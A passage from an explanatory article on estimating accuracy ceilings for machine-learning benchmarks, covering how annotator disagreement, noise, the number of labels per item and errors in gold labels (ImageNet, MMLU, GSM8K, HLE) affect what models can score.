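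These errors are small, but the first simulation drew its shares from the same kind of distribution that BEST assumes. The method also assumes that people vote independently and that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to how people vote. Both assumptions are doubtful for an internet forum, where members can read earlier comments before posting a verdict and a divisive story may attract more replies. If members copy each other, the votes are more unanimous than independent opinions would be, and the estimated ceiling is too high.

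Half the stories in *Scruples* have eight or more verdicts. The collection also has a second part, the dilemmas, in which paid workers choose the less ethical of two actions. In one pair, all five workers chose telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library over putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The test scores, from 2020, are F1 averaged over the possible answers:

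| | Stories | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The human score is a fair guide to the ceiling on the dilemmas, where it is only about four points below BEST, but on the stories it is almost 22 points below. A model that scored 0.60 on the stories would score well above people and still be far below the estimated ceiling. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend human scores as targets for clear-cut tasks and BEST for ambiguous ones.

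### What three votes cannot reveal

No statistical method can recover the ceiling from three labels per item without assumptions about the population. Suppose one population is unanimous on 28% of yes/no questions and evenly split on the rest, while another splits about 76 to 24 on every question. Both have an agreement rate of about 64%, but the ceiling is 64% in the first and about 76% in the second. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in both, three labels per item have the same distribution in each population and can't distinguish the two ceilings.

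Panels of three would be unanimous on 46% of the questions in either population, and every other possible vote would also be equally common in both, however many questions the panels answered. The uncorrected ceiling would be 82% for both. A fitted Dirichlet distribution would match the votes perfectly and give a ceiling of about 73%, which is nine points too high for the first population and three points too low for the second.

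Five labels per question would reveal the difference, because about 33% of panels would be unanimous in the first population and 26% in the second. With only three labels, the estimate depends partly on the shape of the distribution the researcher assumes.

### A range of estimates for GoEmotions

Inoshita therefore reports a range. The method, BACE (bias-corrected affective ceiling estimation), was published in August 2026 and calculates the unavoidable error in three ways. The low estimate uses the observed vote shares without correction. The middle estimate resembles BEST but combines several Dirichlet distributions, because a single one fits poorly when a collection contains both near-unanimous and very divisive texts. The high estimate uses NSB, a 2002 method for very small samples, named after its inventors Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek.

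When the texts in GoEmotions are sorted into seven groups of emotions, the three estimates of the lowest achievable error rate are 0.258, 0.379 and 0.391. The best achievable accuracy could therefore be 74% or 61%. All three methods use the same votes, so the 13-point difference comes entirely from the choice of method.

Inoshita also ran the methods on 100 simulated collections of 2,000 texts, in which the true unavoidable error was 26.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each method's estimates were from this figure on average.

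| Labels per text | Observed shares | Several Dirichlet distributions | NSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7.2 | +0.1 | +6.4 |
| 5 | −4.4 | +0.3 | +4.0 |

The range from the lowest to the highest estimate contained the true value every time. The 95% confidence intervals around the low and high estimates never contained it, because they account for the choice of texts but not for the bias. The middle method did very well, though it had an advantage because the simulation used the kind of distribution it assumes. Even so, with three labels per item, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time.

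To compare classifiers with the ceiling, Inoshita uses the split described earlier, in which one group of annotators sets the ceiling and the other scores the classifier. The study's main classifier, a public model built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, had an error rate of 38.8% on the seven groups. Estimates of the unavoidable share of these errors range from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The lowest estimate comes from the observed shares after a further correction for careless answers. A value above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the ceiling. Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman ability.

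The claim gate is a rule for choosing which conclusions to publish. A claim passes only if it holds at the least favourable end of both the range of estimates and the 95% confidence interval, in both the seven-group and four-group versions. The only claim about GoEmotions that passes is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. This is about 13 of the 38.8 percentage points of error, so the best achievable accuracy is at most about 87%. The classifier's accuracy was 61%, and the higher estimates of irreducible error suggest that it had already reached the limit.

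The true irreducible part may be much larger than 33%. In a simulation with about as few labels per text as GoEmotions, the most cautious method estimated the unavoidable error at 0.216 when it was 0.373, because it counted much of the real disagreement as carelessness. The gate therefore protects against declaring a benchmark finished too early, but it can't show that there is still a lot of room for improvement.

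Inoshita found that three other classifiers, including one built on a larger language model, had error rates between 38.2% and 41.9%. They may all have been close to the limit, or similar training may have left them with similar weaknesses. The study tested only one general-purpose chatbot model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, which had an error rate of 52.6% after seeing eight examples.

More labels per text narrow the range between the low and high estimates of the ceiling. In BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset with about 8.5 labels per text, the two estimates for a four-level intensity rating are 5 points apart, compared with 10 points in the four-group version of GoEmotions, which has 3.4 labels per text.

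### One label on more items

Labels cost money, so benchmark makers must choose between more labels per item and more items. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this choice for benchmarks that compare two models on questions with two possible answers. They assume that the aim is to find which model gives the population's majority answer more often, and that each annotator gives this answer with probability above one half.

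They prove that, with a large enough budget, it is best to collect one label per item. A majority vote of three people is more reliable than one person's answer, but it increases the expected score difference between the models by a factor of at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items increases the difference relative to chance variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

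Suppose two models are 70% and 80% accurate, each label is right 75% of the time, and the benchmark's makers can afford 300 labels. If the models' errors and the label errors are independent, one label on each of 300 items identifies the better model about 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for three labels on each of 100 items.

The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt checked almost five billion combinations of budget, model accuracy and label quality by computer and found no exception beyond rounding errors. One label per item can also be enough to rank many models. If labels are right 75% of the time, 1,500 of them are enough to pick out, with 95% confidence, a model with 85% accuracy from more than a dozen rivals whose accuracy is at most 75%.

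The advice may fail if wrong labels tend to favour the worse model, for instance because its developers trained it on part of the test set, or if new items are expensive to find or write. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for measuring a model's exact error rate, as opposed to ranking models. A single label per item gives no direct information about disagreement, so the uncorrected ceiling is always 100%.

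### When ten annotators are too few

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that one, three or five annotators per item are often too few, and that reliable results often require more than ten. They summarise *Forest vs Tree*, a simulation study by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025).

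In each simulation, Pandita and colleagues drew vote shares for many items from a Dirichlet distribution fitted to real data, such as toxicity ratings of online comments or safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Model A drew its answers from the same shares as the human annotators. Model B drew them from shares mixed with random noise, so it was worse by design. They then checked whether a statistical test would detect the difference, with total budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels and between 1 and 500 labels per item.

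For each data set, at least one measure could separate the models reliably with 1,000 labels or fewer. The successful design with the fewest labels almost always had more than ten per item, but the best design depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority answer, Korn and Welty advise adding more items before adding more annotators per item, in line with Dorner and Hardt. More annotators per item help when the score compares the full range of a model's answers with the full range of people's answers.

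An item that splits people 70 to 30 shows why. One model predicts exactly 70% and 30%, and another predicts 100% and 0%. Their score is the total difference between the predicted and observed shares, so lower is better:

| Labels per item | Model that predicts 70/30 | Model that predicts 100/0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.60 |

With one label per item, the observed shares are always 100% and 0%, so the overconfident model scores higher. Adding more items would make this wrong result more certain. Dorner and Hardt's theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns which model picks the majority answer more often, and these two models both pick it every time.

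How many annotators are needed also depends on how the score measures the difference. If models output their probabilities directly, cross-entropy ranks these two correctly on average even with one label per item, because the overconfident model gets an infinite penalty as soon as one person chooses the answer to which it assigned zero probability.

Numerical ratings raise a similar problem. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied scores based on the distance between a model's ratings and the average human rating. They found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer ratings on more items.

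These simulations treat every label as a fresh draw from the population. In practice, the same people label many items, and a strict annotator is strict throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) takes such habits into account. With the average size of a model's rating error as the metric, this raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations. On a set of toxicity ratings, the number rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups labelled separate batches. Reusing annotators also affects ceilings, because if the same five people label an entire benchmark, their votes reflect only their own opinions, however many items there are.

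### A budget for the ceiling itself

Estimating the ceiling requires many labels per item, but not necessarily many items. Suppose the maker of the three-comment benchmark can collect 3,000 labels. Three labels on each of 1,000 comments give an uncorrected ceiling of 86.7%, with a 95% margin of error of about one point. Fifty labels on each of 60 comments give about 80.2%, with a margin of about four points. The first estimate is more precise, but its margin excludes the true value of 80.0%.

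Dorner and Hardt suggest first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find out how people understand the task, and then one label per item for the main test. If a benchmark's makers choose the small sample at random and collect dozens of labels per item from a wide range of people, they can also use it to estimate the ceiling.

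## Disagreement that more labels do not remove

More labels per item give a better estimate of the vote shares, but they do not show why people answered differently. Suppose that, after careful thought, 80% of people would call a comment harmless and 20% would call it offensive, and that everyone clicks the wrong button one time in ten. The share of "harmless" labels is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

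and a thousand labels would only confirm the 74%. If the annotators stopped making slips, the best predictor could match 80% of their labels. It could not match more, because the other 20% is genuine disagreement.

A benchmark maker who treats all of this disagreement as unavoidable will set the limit at 74%. If the test labels come from more careful people, a model that matches 74% of them will seem to have reached the limit, although it could still gain six points. A maker who treats all of the disagreement as noise will set the limit at 100%, and developers may then work toward 20 points that no model can gain.

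### One group of opinion or two

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement about inferences is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five collections, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from "the second sentence is definitely false" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and adjusting for differences in how people used the slider, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

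The ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve if the pair has one right answer and people miss it by random amounts, but several curves if groups of people understand the sentences differently. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture of curves, with the number of curves estimated from those ratings. They then checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability. A cluster that appeared by chance in the fitted ratings would be unlikely to recur in the unseen ones.

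Most pairs needed only one curve, but for 20% of all pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the total weight, and the mixtures rarely predicted the unseen ratings worse than a single curve did. In one such pair, raters split over whether swatting something necessarily means doing it forcefully.

The 20% is only a rough estimate of genuine disagreement. People who misunderstood the slider in the same way would also produce a second curve, and opinions spread evenly along the scale could look like a single wide curve.

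Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences give too little context, and found that disagreement grew with context. They showed raters either two words, two sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters agreed that "boating" may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group remained neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, because longer texts also take more effort to read and could make people careless. But carelessness alone would spread the ratings out rather than sort them into two groups, and the advantage of the mixtures also grew between words and sentences.

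### A hundred labels per pair

Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. It covers 1,514 contested SNLI pairs, 1,599 contested MultiNLI pairs and all 1,532 development items of αNLI, a test in which people choose which of two events better explains how a story ended.

The researchers tested workers on separate, easy items where more than 95% of 50 people had given the same answer, because rejecting people for disagreeing on the items under study would have removed unusual opinions as well as careless workers. For SNLI and MultiNLI, about 40% of applicants failed the entrance test, and the researchers blocked 14% of workers after further checks. The remaining workers still averaged only about 92% on the easy items, so noise could explain a 92-to-8 split in ChaosNLI but not a 50-to-50 split.

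Stricter quality control can hide disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and describes crowdworkers who lose pay when their answers depart from what the client expects. These workers have a reason to report the answer they think others will give. If they do, agreement and the estimated ceiling both rise, even though the workers' own opinions haven't changed.

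In ChaosNLI, the new majority answer differed from the original label for 25.0% of the SNLI pairs, 31.8% of the MultiNLI pairs and 10.6% of the αNLI items. The first two figures are high because the researchers picked contested pairs. The changed pairs make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's.

New workers then gave another 100 labels to each of 200 items from each collection. Their majority answer matched the majority from the first 100 labels on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. When people are almost evenly split, even 100 labels are not enough to determine which answer is more common.

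This second panel also gives a human score to compare with the 2020 models. The table shows accuracy on the contested pairs, measured against both sets of labels.

| Pairs from | Second panel, original labels | Best model, original labels | Second panel, new labels | Best model, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 77.5% | 74.9% | 94% | 78.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66% | 67.4% | 86% | 63.5% |

The best models score about as well as the majority vote of 100 people on the original labels, so they appear to have reached the human upper bound. But the majority vote leads by 15 and 22 points when both are scored on the new labels. The original labels were decided by three votes out of five, and neither people nor models could predict which way such a close vote had gone.

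Nie and colleagues also sorted the items by how much people disagreed. Model accuracy fell from about 90% where agreement was highest to about 50% where it was lowest. The researchers doubted that further progress on the most divisive items would mean much, because a model can only guess at the majority there. They are right about near-ties, but disagreement can't explain all of the models' errors, because the second panel faced the same disagreement and did better. Much of the gap must have come from what the models had not learned about people's answers.

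The models were even worse at predicting the vote shares. On a scale where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap, the two human panels were 0.07 apart on MultiNLI. The best model was 0.31 from the human shares, slightly further than a guess giving all three labels equal probability. Researchers still use the collection. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares models' probabilities with its vote shares, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses its SNLI and MultiNLI parts in work on training language models with ambiguous labels.

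### The same words, a different label

HateXplain is a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used these marks to study why the workers disagreed.

The workers disagreed on about half the posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they chose only "hateful" or "offensive", never "normal". If workers had chosen different labels because they misread the posts, they should often have marked different words. For each pair of workers who disagreed in this way, the researchers divided the number of words both had marked by the number that either had marked. The result was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. On average,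 the words marked by two workers overlapped as much when they chose different labels as when they chose the same one.

This suggests that the workers noticed the same insults but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. The disagreement could still be noise, because a slur is an obvious word to mark even for someone who has misunderstood the definition of "hateful". Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with three labels per post. More detailed instructions might remove some of the disagreement, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but the labels would then record how people apply a rule rather than where they would draw the line themselves.

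The researchers also trained three versions of BERT on the posts. The versions scored 80% to 83% where the three workers had agreed and 55% to 58% where they had not. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot repair the labels of contested posts. That may be true, but even the best possible predictor would show such a gap. Suppose all posts are equally hard, each dividing the population 70 to 30 between two labels. Panels of three will be unanimous on 37% of the posts, and the best predictor will match the majority label of 93% of these panels but only 70% of the others, a gap of 23 points.

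### Whether models hesitate where people disagree

Collecting dozens of labels per item is expensive, so a model's own uncertainty would be useful if it showed where people disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested this with eight fairly small image-recognition models on the CIFAR-10H photographs, which have about 51 labels each, and on FER+, whose faces have up to ten labels each for the emotion shown.

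The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the spread of human answers ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on the photographs and from 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces. The models' uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for human labels in estimating an accuracy ceiling. This is unsurprising, because each training picture had only one label, which carried no information about how much people disagreed.

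Singh and Pakrashi put more weight on the 50.4% of photographs on which all eight models agreed but people did not. But they count people as disagreeing if even one of the 51 annotators differs from the rest. If annotators made mistakes on 2% of clear pictures, all 51 would agree on only 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, of them. All 51 actually agreed on 35.7% of the photographs. Some of the disagreement was real, since people tended to confuse deer with horses and cats with dogs, but many of the pictures they disagreed on were probably not ambiguous. The models' majority contradicted the benchmark's label on only eight of those 5,044 photographs.

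The result for faces is stronger. With ten labels per face, slips at the same rate would leave people unanimous on more than 80% of the faces, but they were unanimous on only 28%. On a third of the faces, all eight models agreed while people disagreed.

### Disagreement deconvolution

A person who gives different answers to the same question on different days must have departed at least once from their usual opinion. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use such reversals to separate noise from stable disagreement. They define a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. For a yes/no question, the method works as follows:

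1. **Measure self-contradiction.** Find how often people change their answer when they see an item again. Jigsaw, a Google unit, published a large set of online comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated labels. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time.
2. **Calculate the flip rate.** This is the chance f that a single answer differs from the person's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-contradiction is 2f(1 − f). For 29.1%, f is 0.176.
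3. **Correct the vote shares.** If a share p of the labels says "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels is (p − f) / (1 − 2f). Six votes out of ten become (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%.
4. **Score against individuals.** Draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares and compare the model's answer with each of them, instead of with one gold label.

The method estimates how many people hold each stable opinion, not what any particular person thinks. When annotators have not labeled the same item more than once, Gordon and colleagues train a program to predict each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, and treat its errors as cases where the annotator's answer differed from their stable opinion.

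They then scored a predictor that always gives the panel's majority answer. Against the gold labels it would get 100% on every task. Its accuracy against individuals was much lower on some of them:

| Task | Against the raw labels | After removing flips |
|---|---|---|
| Is this article credible? | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| How adult is this web page? | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Which sense does this word have? | 98.7% | 99.7% |

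For the articles, removing noise raised the ceiling by more than 13 points, but over a third of the stable opinions still differed from the majority. For the web pages, nearly all the disagreement was stable. The result for the articles is less certain because it rests on 50 articles with no repeated labels. The researchers could estimate flips both with and without repeated labels on the web pages. The method without repeats gave a ceiling of 83.5% there, compared with 79.5% for the method with them, so it may also have set the ceiling for the articles too high.

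Gordon and colleagues also tested an ordinary model for detecting toxic comments. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The model scored 0.973 against the gold labels but only 0.726 against individual annotators' labels. The majority predictor scored 0.734 against individual labels, so the model seems to have almost no room to improve on them.

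The majority predictor's accuracy is the highest any classifier could reach, but its ROC AUC is not, although the researchers describe both as upper limits. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, and a predictor that answers only "yes" or "no" cannot rank comments that get the same answer. On the benchmark of three comments that 0%, 20% and 40% of people find offensive, the majority predictor always answers "no" and gets a ROC AUC of 0.5, while ranking the comments by those shares gives 0.78.

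Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction brought measured accuracy 27% closer to the accuracy against these answers, which still left most of the error. The method also cannot distinguish a stable opinion from a stable misunderstanding, so someone who misreads the instructions in the same way every time counts as genuinely disagreeing. It also treats the changing answers of someone who is truly torn as noise.

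Scoring classifiers against individual people's labels may come closer to what users experience. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers and asked how accurate they seemed. A classifier that matched every gold label seemed less accurate on a set that included ambiguous items than on one with only easy items. Among three classifiers that were all 73% accurate, mistakes lowered perceived accuracy less when people found the items hard themselves.

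### A ceiling belongs to a population

Even with perfectly careful labels, the accuracy ceiling depends on who supplied them and what information the predictor has. Suppose 60% of a website's users are in group A and all call a comment offensive, while the other 40% are in group B and all call it harmless. Without information about who is answering, a predictor can be right at most 60% of the time, by always answering "offensive". If it is also given each user's group, it can be right 100% of the time, even though the users' opinions have not changed.

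Knowing an annotator's group raises the accuracy limit only when the groups favour different answers. For example, group A might make up 60% of annotators and group B the other 40%. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B call a comment offensive, "offensive" is the best answer for both groups, and the limit is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% whether or not the group is known.

The limit also depends on whose opinions count, as in the earlier example of two forums. Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members labelled more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. A ceiling calculated from the students' labels would be a poor guide to how well a model could predict the community's judgement.

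Real models may gain much less from knowing who is answering than the first example suggests. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tried to predict 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 members of the forum that also supplied the stories in *Scruples*. Their models received the title of a story and information about the person judging it, such as that person's other comments. On stories absent from the training data, accuracy was between 66.5% and 69.6%, while always giving the more common verdict would have scored 71%. (The models did slightly better than this simple rule on F1.)

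When the training data included other people's verdicts on the same stories, accuracy rose to between 84% and 86%. The simplest model did equally well whether or not it had trained on verdicts by the person whose verdict it was predicting. Information about the story seems to have mattered far more than information about the person. But a title alone gives a model little information about a new story, so the experiment does not show how much a better-informed model could gain from information about the person.

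### Soft labels and single decisions

A gold label looks the same whether people split 51 to 49 on an item or 99% of them agree. Plank accepts a single label for questions on which people mostly agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She asks benchmark makers to publish every annotator's answer, at least for part of the data, and to score models on how well they predict both the most common answer and the spread of answers. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and warns that attempts to minimise it are likely to hide this complexity.

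Plank also observes that most papers with new methods for learning from disagreement still test them only against gold labels. Such a test can miss the benefit, because a model that learns to give its top answer a probability of 60% instead of 99% still gives the same answer. In the HateXplain study, overall accuracy was 69.1% whether the model was trained on soft labels or majority labels. The soft labels were also crude, since with three votes a label's share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one.

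Gordon and colleagues reply that many systems have to make one decision. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, and YouTube either allows advertising on a video or does not. If 60% of people find a comment harmless and 40% find it threatening, a model that predicts this split exactly gets the best possible score against the soft label. But at least 40% of people will disagree with whatever the website does. Gordon and colleagues therefore want to measure how many people would accept the decision itself.

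This is a good reason to report accuracy against individuals, but not to discard the vote shares, because the best decision can depend on them. Suppose that, for the website, leaving up a comment that a reader finds threatening is three times as bad as removing one that a reader finds harmless. Leaving this comment up has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per reader, and removing it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The website should remove it, although the majority answer is "harmless". If only 10% of people found it threatening, the gold label would be the same, but the expected losses would be 0.3 and 0.9, and the website should leave it up.

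## When the majority answer is wrong

Unlike whether a comment is threatening, whether a patient's retina is damaged doesn't depend on what people think. Most of a panel can be wrong about questions like this. If a benchmark's makers record the panel's majority vote as the gold label, anyone who answers correctly when the majority is wrong loses a point.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a vote is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As more people vote, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

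The earlier formula for a panel's vote applies to five voters, with p in place of the vote share s. The majority is right 83.7% of the time if each voter is right 70% of the time, but only 31.7% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

| Voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% |

Voting makes a panel better at finding the population's majority answer, just as it does for questions of opinion. That answer is correct only if more people are right about the question than wrong.

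### Shared mistakes

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a camel spider mislabelled "tick". Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had a program suggest corrections to such labels and asked five crowdworkers to judge each suggestion. For this picture the program suggested "scorpion", and the workers accepted it, although they could have chosen the correct answer, "neither". Few people know what a camel spider is, so a larger panel would probably have made the same mistake.

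Unclear instructions can also make the majority answer wrong. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked retina specialists to decide from photographs which patients might have a swelling near the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within a circle twice as wide as the study's rule allowed. If most of a panel uses the wider circle, the panel will be wrong about the same photographs however many people join it.

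Suppose that 90% of the questions on a yes/no test are ordinary ones, which each person gets right 80% of the time. The other 10% touch on a common misconception, and each person gets those right only 30% of the time. A typical person scores 75%. If people had a 75% chance on every question, the majority of five would be right 89.6% of the time and the majority of 25 would be right 99.7% of the time. On this test, the figures are only 86.4% and 90.1%, and even a much larger panel can't be expected to do better than about 90%. On the misconception questions, the majority's accuracy falls from 16% with five voters to 2% with 25.

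People in this example answer without consulting one another, but their errors are still correlated. If one person gets a question wrong, the question is more likely to be one of the misconception questions, so the chance that a second person also gets it wrong rises from 25% to 34%.

### Eye doctors and specialist adjudication

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage on a five-step scale, from none to the most advanced form. In the study by Krause and colleagues, three ophthalmologists independently graded about 1,800 photographs, and the majority grade became the panel's answer. To get a better reference, three retina specialists also graded the photographs independently, then discussed each photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which is called adjudication. The table covers the cases with at least moderate damage according to the consensus and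 shows how many of them the doctors had found individually and by majority vote.

| | Individual doctors | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 88.1% |

Voting helped about as much as the jury theorem would suggest. Three independent doctors with the ophthalmologists' individual rates would have found 84.9% of the cases by majority vote. But even the specialists' majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases they recognised after discussion.

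The ophthalmologists' majority vote did much worse on mild damage, grading only 38 of 125 photographs correctly and finding no damage in 67. A missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, was the most common reason their majority differed from the consensus (69 of 193 cases). If most doctors miss the same faint dot, the majority of a larger panel is even more likely to miss it.

Krause and colleagues also trained an image-recognition network, which found 204 of the 210 cases with at least moderate damage. It raised more false alarms than the doctors, partly because the researchers had set it to miss as few cases as possible. The ophthalmologists' majority had missed 34 of the 210 cases. The network missed only six, so it must have found at least 28 of those 34. If the ophthalmologists' majority vote had been the gold label, these detections would have counted as errors.

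Majority-vote labels can also hide progress. When the researchers gave the network sharper images, its ROC AUC for detecting any damage rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus grades, but by less than 1% measured against the majority of the specialists' first grades.

The consensus is a better reference than a vote, but it may still contain errors. The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so they never discussed a mistake that all three made at first. The comparison also somewhat favours the specialists over the ophthalmologists, because the specialists' first grades contributed to the consensus.

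### Audits of gold labels

Northcutt and colleagues checked the test sets of ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. Their program learned from the existing labels and flagged items for which it confidently predicted a different one. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong unless at least three workers confirmed it. By this standard, an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong, from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of doodles.

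The estimated label error rate for ImageNet was 5.8%, but the program had missed many errors. Experts later reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet pictures, half of which the program had not flagged. They spent over a minute on each picture, compared with five seconds for the crowdworkers, and their results raised the estimate to nearly 20%. About half of these errors were incomplete labels rather than false ones, because the picture showed both the labelled object and another one.

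Multiple-choice tests usually take their gold labels from an answer key. MMLU, a 57-subject test widely used in the early 2020s, takes its questions from exams, textbooks and websites. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions per subject, consulting the original source where they could find it. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of the questions are faulty. Some have a wrong key, while others are unclear or have several correct answers. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty and 33% had a wrong key, perhaps because of mistakes in copying from the textbook.

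In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the gold label. They report errors in 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and problems with up to 30% of the questions in reading tests. These figures are minimums, because the check misses any wrong label that all the models reproduce.

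Label errors in benchmarks had been hiding real mistakes by models. Many people had assumed that label errors kept models from scoring above about 95% on GSM8K. But even after cleaning, most of the benchmarks contained questions that some models got wrong, though all or nearly all of the tested models should have found them easy. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%.

In 2026, several groups audited harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists review each question and answer, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. A question could also fail because of ambiguous wording, so these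 figures don't show that most of the answers were wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks, mostly ones that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. They identified 308 errors. Of these, 194 were faults in the question or the reference answer, 95 were correct answers that the grading program had rejected, and only 19 were mistakes by the model. These numbers do not give the share of faulty questions in the benchmarks. For four of the six, the physicists saw only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would not have noticed a wrong reference answer that the model reproduced.

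Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score on HLE's physics questions also rose, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this is weaker evidence because they removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in an earlier run, so removing them would by itself have raised its score considerably.

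| Test set | Source of the gold labels | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (sound clips) | Majority vote of three listeners | At least 1.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Crowdworkers who confirmed what a picture showed | 6% to 20% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | The people who wrote the problems | At least 5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Answer keys | 6.5% |
| HLE (physics sample) | Experts who wrote the questions | 16% |
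| CMT-Benchmark (physics) | Researchers who wrote the questions | 60% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the auditors defined faults differently and some searched more thoroughly than others. Still, expert authorship clearly doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. The hardest tests have the highest percentages, perhaps because few people can check such questions and a missing assumption is easy to overlook.

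### The score of a perfect solver

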